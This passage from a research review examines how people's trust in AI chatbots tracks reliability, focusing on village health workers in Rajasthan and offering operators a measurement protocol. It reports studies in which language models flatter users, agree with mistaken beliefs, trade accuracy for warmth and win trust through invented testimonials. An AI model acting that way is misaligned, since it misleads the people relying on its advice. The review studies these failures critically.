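where group b contains n_b of the N answers. The corresponding measure of discrimination, the *area under the curve* or AUC, is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Someone who said "80%" about every answer from the system in the example would have a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5, which is user C's problem again.

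In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a language model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. People's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, reached about 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for them, so the amount of overconfidence may not carry over to newer systems. Showing people a model's internal confidence wouldn't completely solve the problem either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that such signals typically have an AUC between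 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

None of these measures shows how much each fault worsens a person's decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a person with an ideal decision-maker and splits her shortfall into the loss from accepting too many or too few answers and the loss from accepting the wrong ones. To separate the two, it also compares her with a decision-maker who must accept the same number of answers as she does but chooses them as well as possible.

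In the example, an ideal user who could spot every error would accept the 80 right answers, reject the 20 wrong ones and score 90. A accepts 92 answers. The best choice of 92 would be all 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which would score 84. A therefore loses six points by accepting too many answers and another four by choosing badly which ones to accept.

| User | d′ | c | Points lost through acceptance rate | Points lost through poor discrimination |
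|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −1.24 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2.12 | −0.22 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | −0.84 | 0 | 16 |

A has a much lower d′ than B, but both lose four points through discrimination, because A rejects so few answers that choosing better which ones to reject would gain little. A should start by rejecting more answers.

The ideal user in the example is unrealistic. Guo and colleagues instead estimate the best a rational person could do with the available information, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagree. This benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different, because an analyst who already knows the outcomes can find a rule that fits them all.

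Guo and colleagues' method changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

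### Which reliability to use

All of these calculations need a value for the system's reliability. The model's accuracy when tested alone is the most convenient value, but it is often misleading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely conditions and decide what to do. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better on either measure than the group that chose its own sources.

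Someone who trusted these models because of the 94.9% would have badly overestimated how much they would help her. Some people may have left out a symptom or failed to recognise the right condition when a reply named it, so the low figure doesn't mean that the models gave wrong answers two times in three. The study attributes the problem to how people and models interact, and reports that neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. All three models are now old, so the gap could be smaller today.

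*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests on tidy case descriptions skip the stage at which a patient turns vague discomfort into a question. The problem also appears outside medicine. For *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman turned 396 test questions into 7,336 conversations between people and two language models. A model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

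The reliability of a local system should therefore be measured by how often it correctly answers the questions people really ask, in their own words. Graders should mark each answer twice, once for whether it was correct for the question as typed and once for whether it suited the person's situation, as far as anyone can find out. Suppose a woman asks what to take for a headache and doesn't mention that she is pregnant. A reply that recommends an ordinary painkiller might be correct for the question but wrong for her. The operator could fix this by making the system ask a question before it answers, but correcting its documents wouldn't help.

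Operators should also measure whether people achieve more with the system than without it, because a system can give excellent answers and still help villagers no more than asking the nurse would.

### Whether trust falls when reliability falls

Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if a system's trustworthiness causes it, so a test has to vary how trustworthy the system is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often the student came to agree with it.

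When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In a second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

In a questionnaire at the end of the second experiment, the students rated on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave 3.0 to the assistant that was always right, and 4.0 both to the one that was always wrong and to the one that was wrong half the time. The questionnaire alone would have suggested that trust was tracking reliability to some extent, but the students' final decisions showed no sign of this.

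A third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that the student had already answered correctly and very confidently. On this question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and feedback, 67% gave in to the assistant that had been right every time until then, and 21% to the one that had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students with feedback had good reason to trust the first assistant, but most of them still ended up with the wrong answer. Because trust can closely follow a system's record without helping people spot its next error, operators have to measure both how well trust matches the record and how often people catch wrong answers.

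These were single sessions with little at stake. Studies over months are rarer and weaker. The three-wave survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* had no comparison group and only 21, 36 and 23 participants, all from one German university. Some people left or joined between waves, so an apparent change in attitude could reflect a change in who replied. The survey included problems with known answers, which is unusual. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of participants were right, and the share who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. But only participants who had used ChatGPT on the problem were asked what they believed, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

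*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI system although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust could reflect good calibration or growing complacency, and telling the two apart requires a record of which advice they accepted.

### Reading trust from logs

Logs are attractive because they take up none of the users' time. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting of 77 people from two universities. Participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot into which the researchers had inserted plausible errors. People whose final work contained more of these errors tended to skip the instructions, paste whole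 passages and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the error, so counting follow-up questions in the logs as checking would have misclassified their behaviour.

The study has limits that matter for a village. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and to take the task seriously or risk losing some of their pay, which may have pushed them to rely on it. The measure also counted only the errors participants accepted, so someone who distrusted everything would have looked like a careful user. Much of the behaviour involved a mouse and a split screen, which a health worker using WhatsApp on a phone doesn't have.

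Conversations contain other clues, such as a user returning to complain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations for people harmed by an AI system that had distorted their beliefs or actions. Its method could confirm harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI endorsed still held those beliefs. Someone who gives a child the wrong dose of medicine on a bot's advice may likewise never report the mistake to it.

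*CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tests a chatbot that scores the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during use, and issues a warning when the difference passes a threshold. The test covered 15 sessions, with 144 recorded steps, on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's output. The trustworthiness score starts from a general benchmark, and an observer then adjusts it by hand, so it doesn't measure how good the answers were.

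The method's main weakness is that it compares two overall scores, and better data would not fix this. User C accepts 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so C would appear perfectly calibrated and never receive a warning. Ding and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way, and recommend comparing the underlying evidence instead of the scores.

### A protocol for a community

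An operator can combine the better parts of these methods in a routine repeated every few months. The operator starts with a random sample of real questions and the system's replies, and needs to count "I don't know" replies separately because they are neither right nor wrong.

Estimating F, the share of wrong answers that people accept, takes a larger sample than estimating reliability. If the system is right 85% of the time, grading 300 answers will estimate its reliability to within about four percentage points. But only about 45 of those answers will be wrong, so the estimate of F could be off by 15 points in either direction, or by nearly 30 for a group that asked a quarter of the questions. It is better to grade 1,000 answers, which should include about 150 wrong ones, then ask users about all of those and about 150 of the right ones. That reduces the uncertainty in F to about eight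 points. The margins will be wider if a few people ask most of the questions.

Two experts who know local practice should grade each answer without seeing what the user did with it. The two doctors who marked the Rajasthan bot's answers before its launch arrived at figures nine percentage points apart. Unless graders mark some of the same answers, nobody can tell whether such a gap comes from the answers or from the graders. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a 2024 study in Lagos, Nigeria, offers useful criteria: accuracy, safety, completeness, empathy, fit to the local context and overall preference. It used them to compare answers that doctors, nurses and community health workers wrote with and without ChatGPT.

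Many answers will be partly right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) names this as one reason overreliance on language models is hard to measure. To calculate H and F, graders can decide whether it would have been acceptable to act on each answer as it stood. They should separately record how much harm a wrong answer could do.

Next, someone independent of the operator asks users what they did with particular answers, within a few days of receiving them if possible. The interviewer asks whether they acted on each answer, checked it, or ignored it, and whether they already knew it. If they checked it, the interviewer asks who or what they consulted. Their replies may still be inaccurate, but one recent answer is easier to recall than a general habit. A follow-up question in the system's logs or a supervisor's memory of a call can confirm some of what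 they say.

The operator can then calculate reliability, acceptance, H and F for each group of users and each type of question, because overall figures can hide differences between them. Suppose people ask 80 questions about diet, on which the bot is right 95% of the time, and 20 about dosages, on which it is right half the time. If they accept every diet answer and reject every dosage answer, they will accept 88% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones. That looks like good discrimination, but they can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either type. They have learned that the bot is bad at dosages, which is useful, but they also reject ten correct dosage answers.

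How well people tell right answers from wrong ones is also likely to vary with what they know. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students felt confident about the first question. The assistant had no track record at that point, and it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the final questions, about which students knew little, it was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

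The operator should repeat the grading after every model update, since a newer model may not be better at the local task. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 patient descriptions, ten times each. The best model reached 74% accuracy, and newer models did not improve overall. On the day of an update, the operator can run a quick check by asking a fixed set of local questions several times each. This can't replace grading a fresh sample, because people start asking new things.

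Updates also let the operator test whether trust responds to reliability. The operator can introduce the new model in half the villages, chosen at random, and in the other half a month or two later. Suppose reliability falls from 90% to 75% in the first group and acceptance falls from 88% to 82%, while acceptance in the villages still using the old model falls from 88% to 87%. The update has reduced acceptance by about five points for a 15-point loss of reliability, so trust has responded, but weakly. If people's ratings also stay high, something other than the quality of the answers is sustaining their trust.

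A result of zero could mean that users had no way to find out when the assistant was wrong, which is why the students who received no feedback didn't change their behaviour. Researchers should ask users whether they noticed any errors. They could also give some villages a monthly report of what the graders found, to see whether trust follows reliability once people have the information.

### Cost, privacy and planted errors

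Most of the work is grading by experts. If an answer takes three minutes to grade, two experts who both grade the same 1,000 answers will need 100 hours in total, and 300 short interviews might take another 25. A charity with 20 users can't spare that much time and may not receive 1,000 questions in a year. It could grade every answer on the few topics where an error would be dangerous and a small random sample of the rest. It would learn roughly how reliable the system is and find some serious errors, but learn little about discrimination. Several operators using the same system could share the grading, as long as each still interviews its own users.

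Privacy problems are harder to solve with money. The questions most worth grading may be about contraception, violence at home or debt, and a health worker's question may describe a patient who never agreed to take part. Removing names helps less in a small place, where "a woman expecting twins" may identify someone. Publishing results by group can also identify people if a group has only three members. Measurement can also skew the sample if users who feel watched hold back sensitive questions, as some did in Rajasthan. Users should know who reads their questions and be able to keep a conversation out of the sample. The sample will then miss some sensitive topics, and the operator should say so when it reports the results.

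Waiting for natural errors is slow if the system is good, so researchers may want to plant some. Jones and colleagues told students in advance that the study involved some deception, and afterwards gave them the correct answer to every question. Those safeguards work for laboratory puzzles, but in a live health service a planted error could injure someone before researchers corrected it. Users also share answers with colleagues, so the error could reach people whom the researchers wouldn't know to debrief.

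A safer method is to plant errors in a training session with invented patients, after telling participants that some answers will be wrong. The warning will make them more alert than usual, so the results will probably show how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones at their best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test that rewards people only for catching errors rewards suspicion. It recommends also including true but surprising statements and counting how often people reject them.

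Natural errors raise their own ethical problem. Researchers measuring whether a user accepted a wrong answer would prefer not to intervene, but once a grader knows that an answer is dangerous, somebody has to warn the user. The operator should correct serious errors at once, even if this loses data. For minor errors, the interviewer can ask what the user did and then give her the right answer in the same conversation.

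## Controlled experiments on how AI behaviour changes trust

An experimenter can plant errors that would be dangerous in a working clinic, then count how often people accept right and wrong answers. An AI behaviour improves discrimination between the two if it raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Most experiments on trust in AI report only a trust rating, which doesn't measure this difference.

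### Four voices for the same advice

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, measured both kinds of acceptance among 61 village health workers in Rajasthan. None of the workers had used a chatbot built on a language model. They looked at mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a bot gave the same advice, framed in one of four ways. When asked when to give the tuberculosis vaccine, the neutral bot said at birth, or within a year if missed. The second bot added that 84% of health workers in the area did this. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, a local colleague, and the fourth to Health Department guidelines.

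Each worker compared the bots in pairs and chose which she preferred. She then saw four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow each one. About half of the advice was wrong. The table combines routine questions with harder ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. The counts are calculated from percentages published by Wadhwa and colleagues.

| Voice | Comparisons won (of 61) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
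|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most colleagues do | 36 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| One colleague's story | 53 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health Department | 11 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The colleague's story raised acceptance of wrong advice by about 40 percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of right advice. This trust was almost purely manipulated, and it came from the bot the workers liked best. The bot wrongly told one worker that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule, but she supposed it was new and agreed because the bot said a colleague had given the same advice.

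The Health Department's name had the opposite effect. In interviews, workers said that the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. This is surprising, because an appeal to authority would be expected to make people less critical, and one user of the earlier Rajasthan chatbot said that whatever the government says is correct. But the researchers had taken the questions from the workers' training, so the workers could recognise a false claim about the guidelines. A villager who has never seen the guidelines couldn't. The effect may also fade once people have read the official style every day for months.

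The groups are small, but a gap between 8% and 55% is too large to be due to chance. A bigger doubt is that the workers were telling a researcher what they would do, not treating real patients. The colleagues' stories were also invented, which the researchers told the workers afterwards. A bot in real use that quoted invented colleagues would be lying to its users, but a true report from a colleague who had tried something would be real, though weak, evidence.

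### Agreement and flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models, all now old, with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

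The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that was either supportive or critical. After these live conversations, people with the supportive bot felt 25% more in the right than those with the critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the bot's ability 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

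In the imagined disputes, the supportive reply was generally agreed to be wrong, so the extra trust went to the worse advice. The live experiment is harder to interpret. The critical bot was told to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified regardless of what they had done, so it may have been wrong about as often as the supportive one. There was also no neutral bot, so some of the difference in trust may come from people trusting the critical bot less. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral bot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

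In one experiment, participants trusted a reply more if they believed a person, rather than a machine, had written it. But this belief made no detectable difference to how much sycophantic replies swayed their judgement.

Agreement is persuasive because from an honest adviser it would be good evidence. Imagine that a health worker's own beliefs about yes-or-no questions are right 70% of the time, and that an independent bot is right 90% of the time. If the bot agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to

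(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95.

If the bot agrees with whatever she says, the chance stays at 0.7. Both bots give her the same reply, so she has no reason to feel less sure after hearing from the second. A bot like this would have agreed with the worker who believed in taking iron tablets at night. She could expose it by asking again and claiming to believe the opposite, but few people test an adviser who has just agreed with them.

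Praise can make a chatbot's agreement less effective at winning trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view, and that either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone. Moving towards a person's opinion raised trust in the neutral bot but lowered trust in the complimentary one, which seemed less authentic when it did so. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in their own study, where a warm style slightly weakened the effect of agreement on moral trust. The discussion of cars had no right answer, so Sun and Wang's experiment can't show whether people accepted more errors. Still, if users complain about gushing and the operator removes only the compliments, the bot may become more persuasive when it agrees with their mistakes.

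### Warmth and human likeness

A friendly manner may also change the content of an AI's answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be more empathetic and informal while trying to keep their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

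The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. To check whether retraining alone caused the extra errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better.

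The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on one of them. An operator who looked only at these scores would probably miss the problem. In a clinic, the people most likely to get a wrong answer would be those who were upset and already mistaken about their condition.

The five models are old, and the study does not show that warmth has to reduce accuracy, so better training may avoid the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so they did not measure whether warmth raised trust. If warmth does raise trust, the result is worse than ordinary manipulated trust, because people would trust the models more as they became less reliable.

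*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested developers' common assumption that people will trust a chatbot more if it seems human. The 2,400 participants came from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some talked to a plain, factual chatbot with a robot icon. Others talked to one with a human name and icon, casual language and varying delays, one that was warm and asked friendly questions, or one that combined all these features. The most human-like version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but it did not seem more competent or intelligent.

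The friendly persona did not consistently raise trust, either in the questionnaire or in a game where participants could trust the chatbot with real money. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on culture, and that a design that raises trust in one country may lower it in another. With about 100 people per version in each country, some of these differences may be due to chance. The result is still a reason not to assume that people in different places will respond to a friendly persona in the same way.

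### Four weeks instead of one session

Nearly all experiments on trust in AI last less than an hour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". They could adjust the strength of the change, which let them compare several levels. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

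After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. People never found these versions more helpful (the average difference was 0.2 points), but they became more attached to them. People were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of reliance that covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Moderately friendly versions had the largest effects, and the most intense ones put people off.

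So users reported relying more on a system that they found no more useful. The increase was small, and the questionnaire did not record whether the advice they acted on was right. A single-session study would have overstated how much people liked the friendly versions and missed how attachment grew.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text, neutral voice or expressive voice. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the end also depended on it more emotionally. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so dependence might have produced the trust, or something about the person might have produced both.

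The experiment assigned the voices at random. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those with the expressive voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, which counts against the idea that an expressive machine must create dependence. But the expressive voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and people who spent more time tended to be more dependent. Comparing people with equal use may therefore hide part of the voice's effect.

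Even in these longer studies, conditions differed from those in a village. The participants were volunteers who did not know each other, and the researchers set how often they should talk to the chatbot and, for many, what about. The stakes were even lower in the shorter studies. In the preprint of the sycophancy paper, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report paying participants $4 for a 20-minute session. None of the participants in these studies lost a patient's confidence by acting on a bad answer, or heard from a neighbour that the chatbot had been wrong.

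The absence of neighbours from the experiments probably matters most. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's track record affected how persuasive it was only when students learned the right answers. The effect of a pleasant manner may wear off faster in a community that finds out about errors than in a laboratory. If errors stay hidden, there is less to counteract that effect, and the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues found could strengthen it.

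### Whether people need warmth before they will ask

Designers of health chatbots can reply that a bot can't help people who are afraid to consult it. The interviews by Wadhwa and colleagues support this. One worker recorded 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100, and when she asked for help, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 others, so she stopped asking about her mistakes. She thought she would learn faster from a bot that talked like the colleague bot. Another worker said she could ask the colleague bot about menstruation or family planning but would feel judged by a doctor or the official bot.

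The results in the table allow a rough comparison of the two bots. Suppose each bot is right nine times in ten, and workers bring 100 questions to the colleague bot but only 70 to the Health Department bot. At the acceptance rates Wadhwa and colleagues found, they would act on about 77 right answers and 9 wrong ones from the colleague bot, and on about 57 right answers and 1 wrong one from the Health Department bot. The colleague bot is then the better choice only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of acting on a right one. That might be true of advice on menstrual cramps but is unlikely to be true of drug doses. The 30-question difference is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it, so an operator would have to measure how many questions people hold back.

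Warmth may also do less than designers expect to make people comfortable sharing personal information. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated that comfort at 68 out of 100 on average across relationship-seeking and cold versions of the AI. The relationship-seeking versions raised the rating by only 2.5 points. But unlike a health worker, those participants had no supervisor who might read what they wrote.

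Users may feel safe without being safe. A worker who fears a scolding has good reason to relax if nobody who could punish her can see her questions. If her employer reads them, the bot's warm tone encourages her to take a risk she doesn't know about and manipulates her into trusting its discretion, even if all its medical answers are right. Whatever the bot's tone, an operator can make people safer by restricting who sees their questions and telling them so.

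Wadhwa and colleagues recommend changing the framing to suit the situation. For example, a bot could respond kindly to an embarrassing question, then state the dose plainly and cite the guideline it comes from. They didn't test such a bot, and the kindness might affect how people judge the dose.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Language models tend to sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reviews evidence that fluent, confident writing leads people to overestimate how reliable a model is. Having the system express doubt helps only if it expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

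In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

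Steyvers and colleagues also reworded a language model's explanations to match its internal confidence. People's trust then matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A system's expressions of doubt can be useful even if they are imperfect, but the user needs another source of answers. The system in the example of users A, B and C gets 80 of 100 answers right. Suppose it says "I'm not sure" about 30 answers, 12 of them wrong and 18 right. A user who accepts only the other 70 accepts 62 of the 80 right answers (78%) and 8 of the 20 wrong ones (40%). If the system had expressed doubt about 30 answers at random, she would have accepted 70% of each.

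Her gain depends on how she handles the 30 doubtful answers. If she asks a nurse who is right nine times in ten, she gets 62 + 27 = 89 right answers. If she has to guess and is right half the time, she gets 62 + 15 = 77, fewer than the 80 she would get by ignoring the warnings and using the doubtful answers, 60% of which are right. A bot that declines to answer those 30 questions removes that option, so declining makes most sense where someone competent takes over, as the nurse-midwives were supposed to in Rajasthan.

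A warning on every answer can't tell her which ones to check, so it will only lower her trust overall.

### Sources, explanations and deciding first

A source can help a user tell right answers from wrong ones if the user checks it, because a genuine document is less likely to support a wrong answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested sources and explanations separately with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations made them rely less on wrong answers.

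A reference can also make people trust an answer even if they never open it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were made up or irrelevant, but lost trust once they checked them. For a health worker in the field, "page 12 of your handbook" is a better reference than a link to a medical journal in English, because she can check the handbook while the patient waits but may be unable to read the journal.

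This may help explain why the Health Department bot succeeded. Its wording worked somewhat like a citation to guidelines the workers knew from training. The colleague bot also gave a source, but nobody could call Radhika to check.

Explanations by AI systems have a poor record in experiments like these, although the two-sided arguments tested by Palod and colleagues did reduce acceptance of wrong answers. Explanations can also help when they make answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made an error easy to spot. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. But an error is harder to spot in a fluent,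 easy-to-follow paragraph about iron absorption than in a maze, where people can see whether a path goes through a wall.

Another approach makes people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 199 people and a simulated AI. It compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so such a design might help the most confident health workers and do little for the others.

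The health workers in Rajasthan likewise preferred the bot that misled them most. An operator who chooses a design by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leaves users least able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A worker who decides on her own answer before consulting a language model should write it down outside the chat. If she types it in and asks the model to confirm it, a sycophantic model may agree even when she is wrong. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, including a wrong belief in the question made both the original models and the warm ones less accurate, and the warm models' accuracy fell further.

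### Apologies after an error

People react very differently to discovering an error. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the chatbot users, 49% said that false answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those with a large loss had never heard of the problem until the survey showed them an example. Unchanged trust can be reasonable if someone already expected errors, but it can also mean they aren't paying attention, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

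Much of the experimental work on trust repair uses robots. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave a further reason to trust it. Each approach could restore trust if used when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if used straight after the mistake. A robot that still had the fault could have made the same promise at the same moment, so most of the recovered trust looks manipulated. This matters a good deal in an evacuation, where people have also followed a plainly faulty robot.

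Verbal attempts to repair trust become less effective as errors pile up. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up working about equally well, and denials worked worst. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people eventually give more weight to a machine's record of failure than to what it says about that record. But a local system that gets one answer in fifty wrong might take months to make a third error that anyone notices.

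Deception does more lasting damage to trust than failure does, at least between people. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants trusted a partner with money and the partner let them down. A series of trustworthy actions restored their trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and good behaviour. The size of the effect may differ for a chatbot, but if the finding carries over, an operator who hides an error risks losing trust that it can't fully regain.

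If an AI system apologises for an error but becomes no more reliable, people whose trust recovers usually trust it too much. A worker who finds one error in 20 answers should think less of the system than if she had found none. If the apology restores her earlier opinion, she is no longer taking the error into account.

An apology could still be evidence that the operator has corrected the cause of an error. Suppose that half of operators correct the cause, and that 90% of those apologise. If 80% of the others also apologise, because apologising is easy, an apology raises the chance of a correction only from 50% to 53%. Suppose the operator also invites users to ask the question again in their own words, and that 90% of operators who corrected the cause would pass this test but only 10% of the others would. A pass alone raises the chance from 50% to 90%, so it is much stronger evidence than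 the apology.

In one case, trust should recover even though the system has not improved. A user might give up on a good bot if the first answer she checks is wrong, because with nothing else to go on she would put its reliability at one in three. If independent experts have graded 300 of its answers and found 285 right, the operator should tell her, which would give her good reason to come back. If a charming apology brought her back instead, her decision would be right only by luck, because an apology is not evidence that the bot is reliable.

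## Chatbots deployed in villages, clinics and public services

Controlled experiments can measure how many errors people accept, but their participants rarely have a real patient or crop at stake. Users in field deployments are doing real work, but few studies of these deployments record whether users accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Most ask users whether they liked the system, and only a few also check whether it was of any benefit.

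### Twenty health workers in Rajasthan

Ramjee and colleagues followed the WhatsApp chatbot in Rajasthan for 107 days in 2024, and the 20 village health workers sent it 1,761 messages in that time. They interviewed 18 of the workers and 10 of the 15 nurse-midwives who had agreed to answer questions the bot could not. The two workers they left out had asked fewer than ten questions, so the interviews exclude anyone who gave up on the bot early.

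Use was very uneven. One worker sent 555 messages, almost a third of the total, and two sent none. Workers typed 251 messages and spoke 470. The other 1,040 were follow-up questions that the bot suggested and workers tapped. Workers therefore judged the bot mostly on questions it had suggested. If it answered those better than the questions workers thought of themselves, it seemed more reliable than it was on their own questions.

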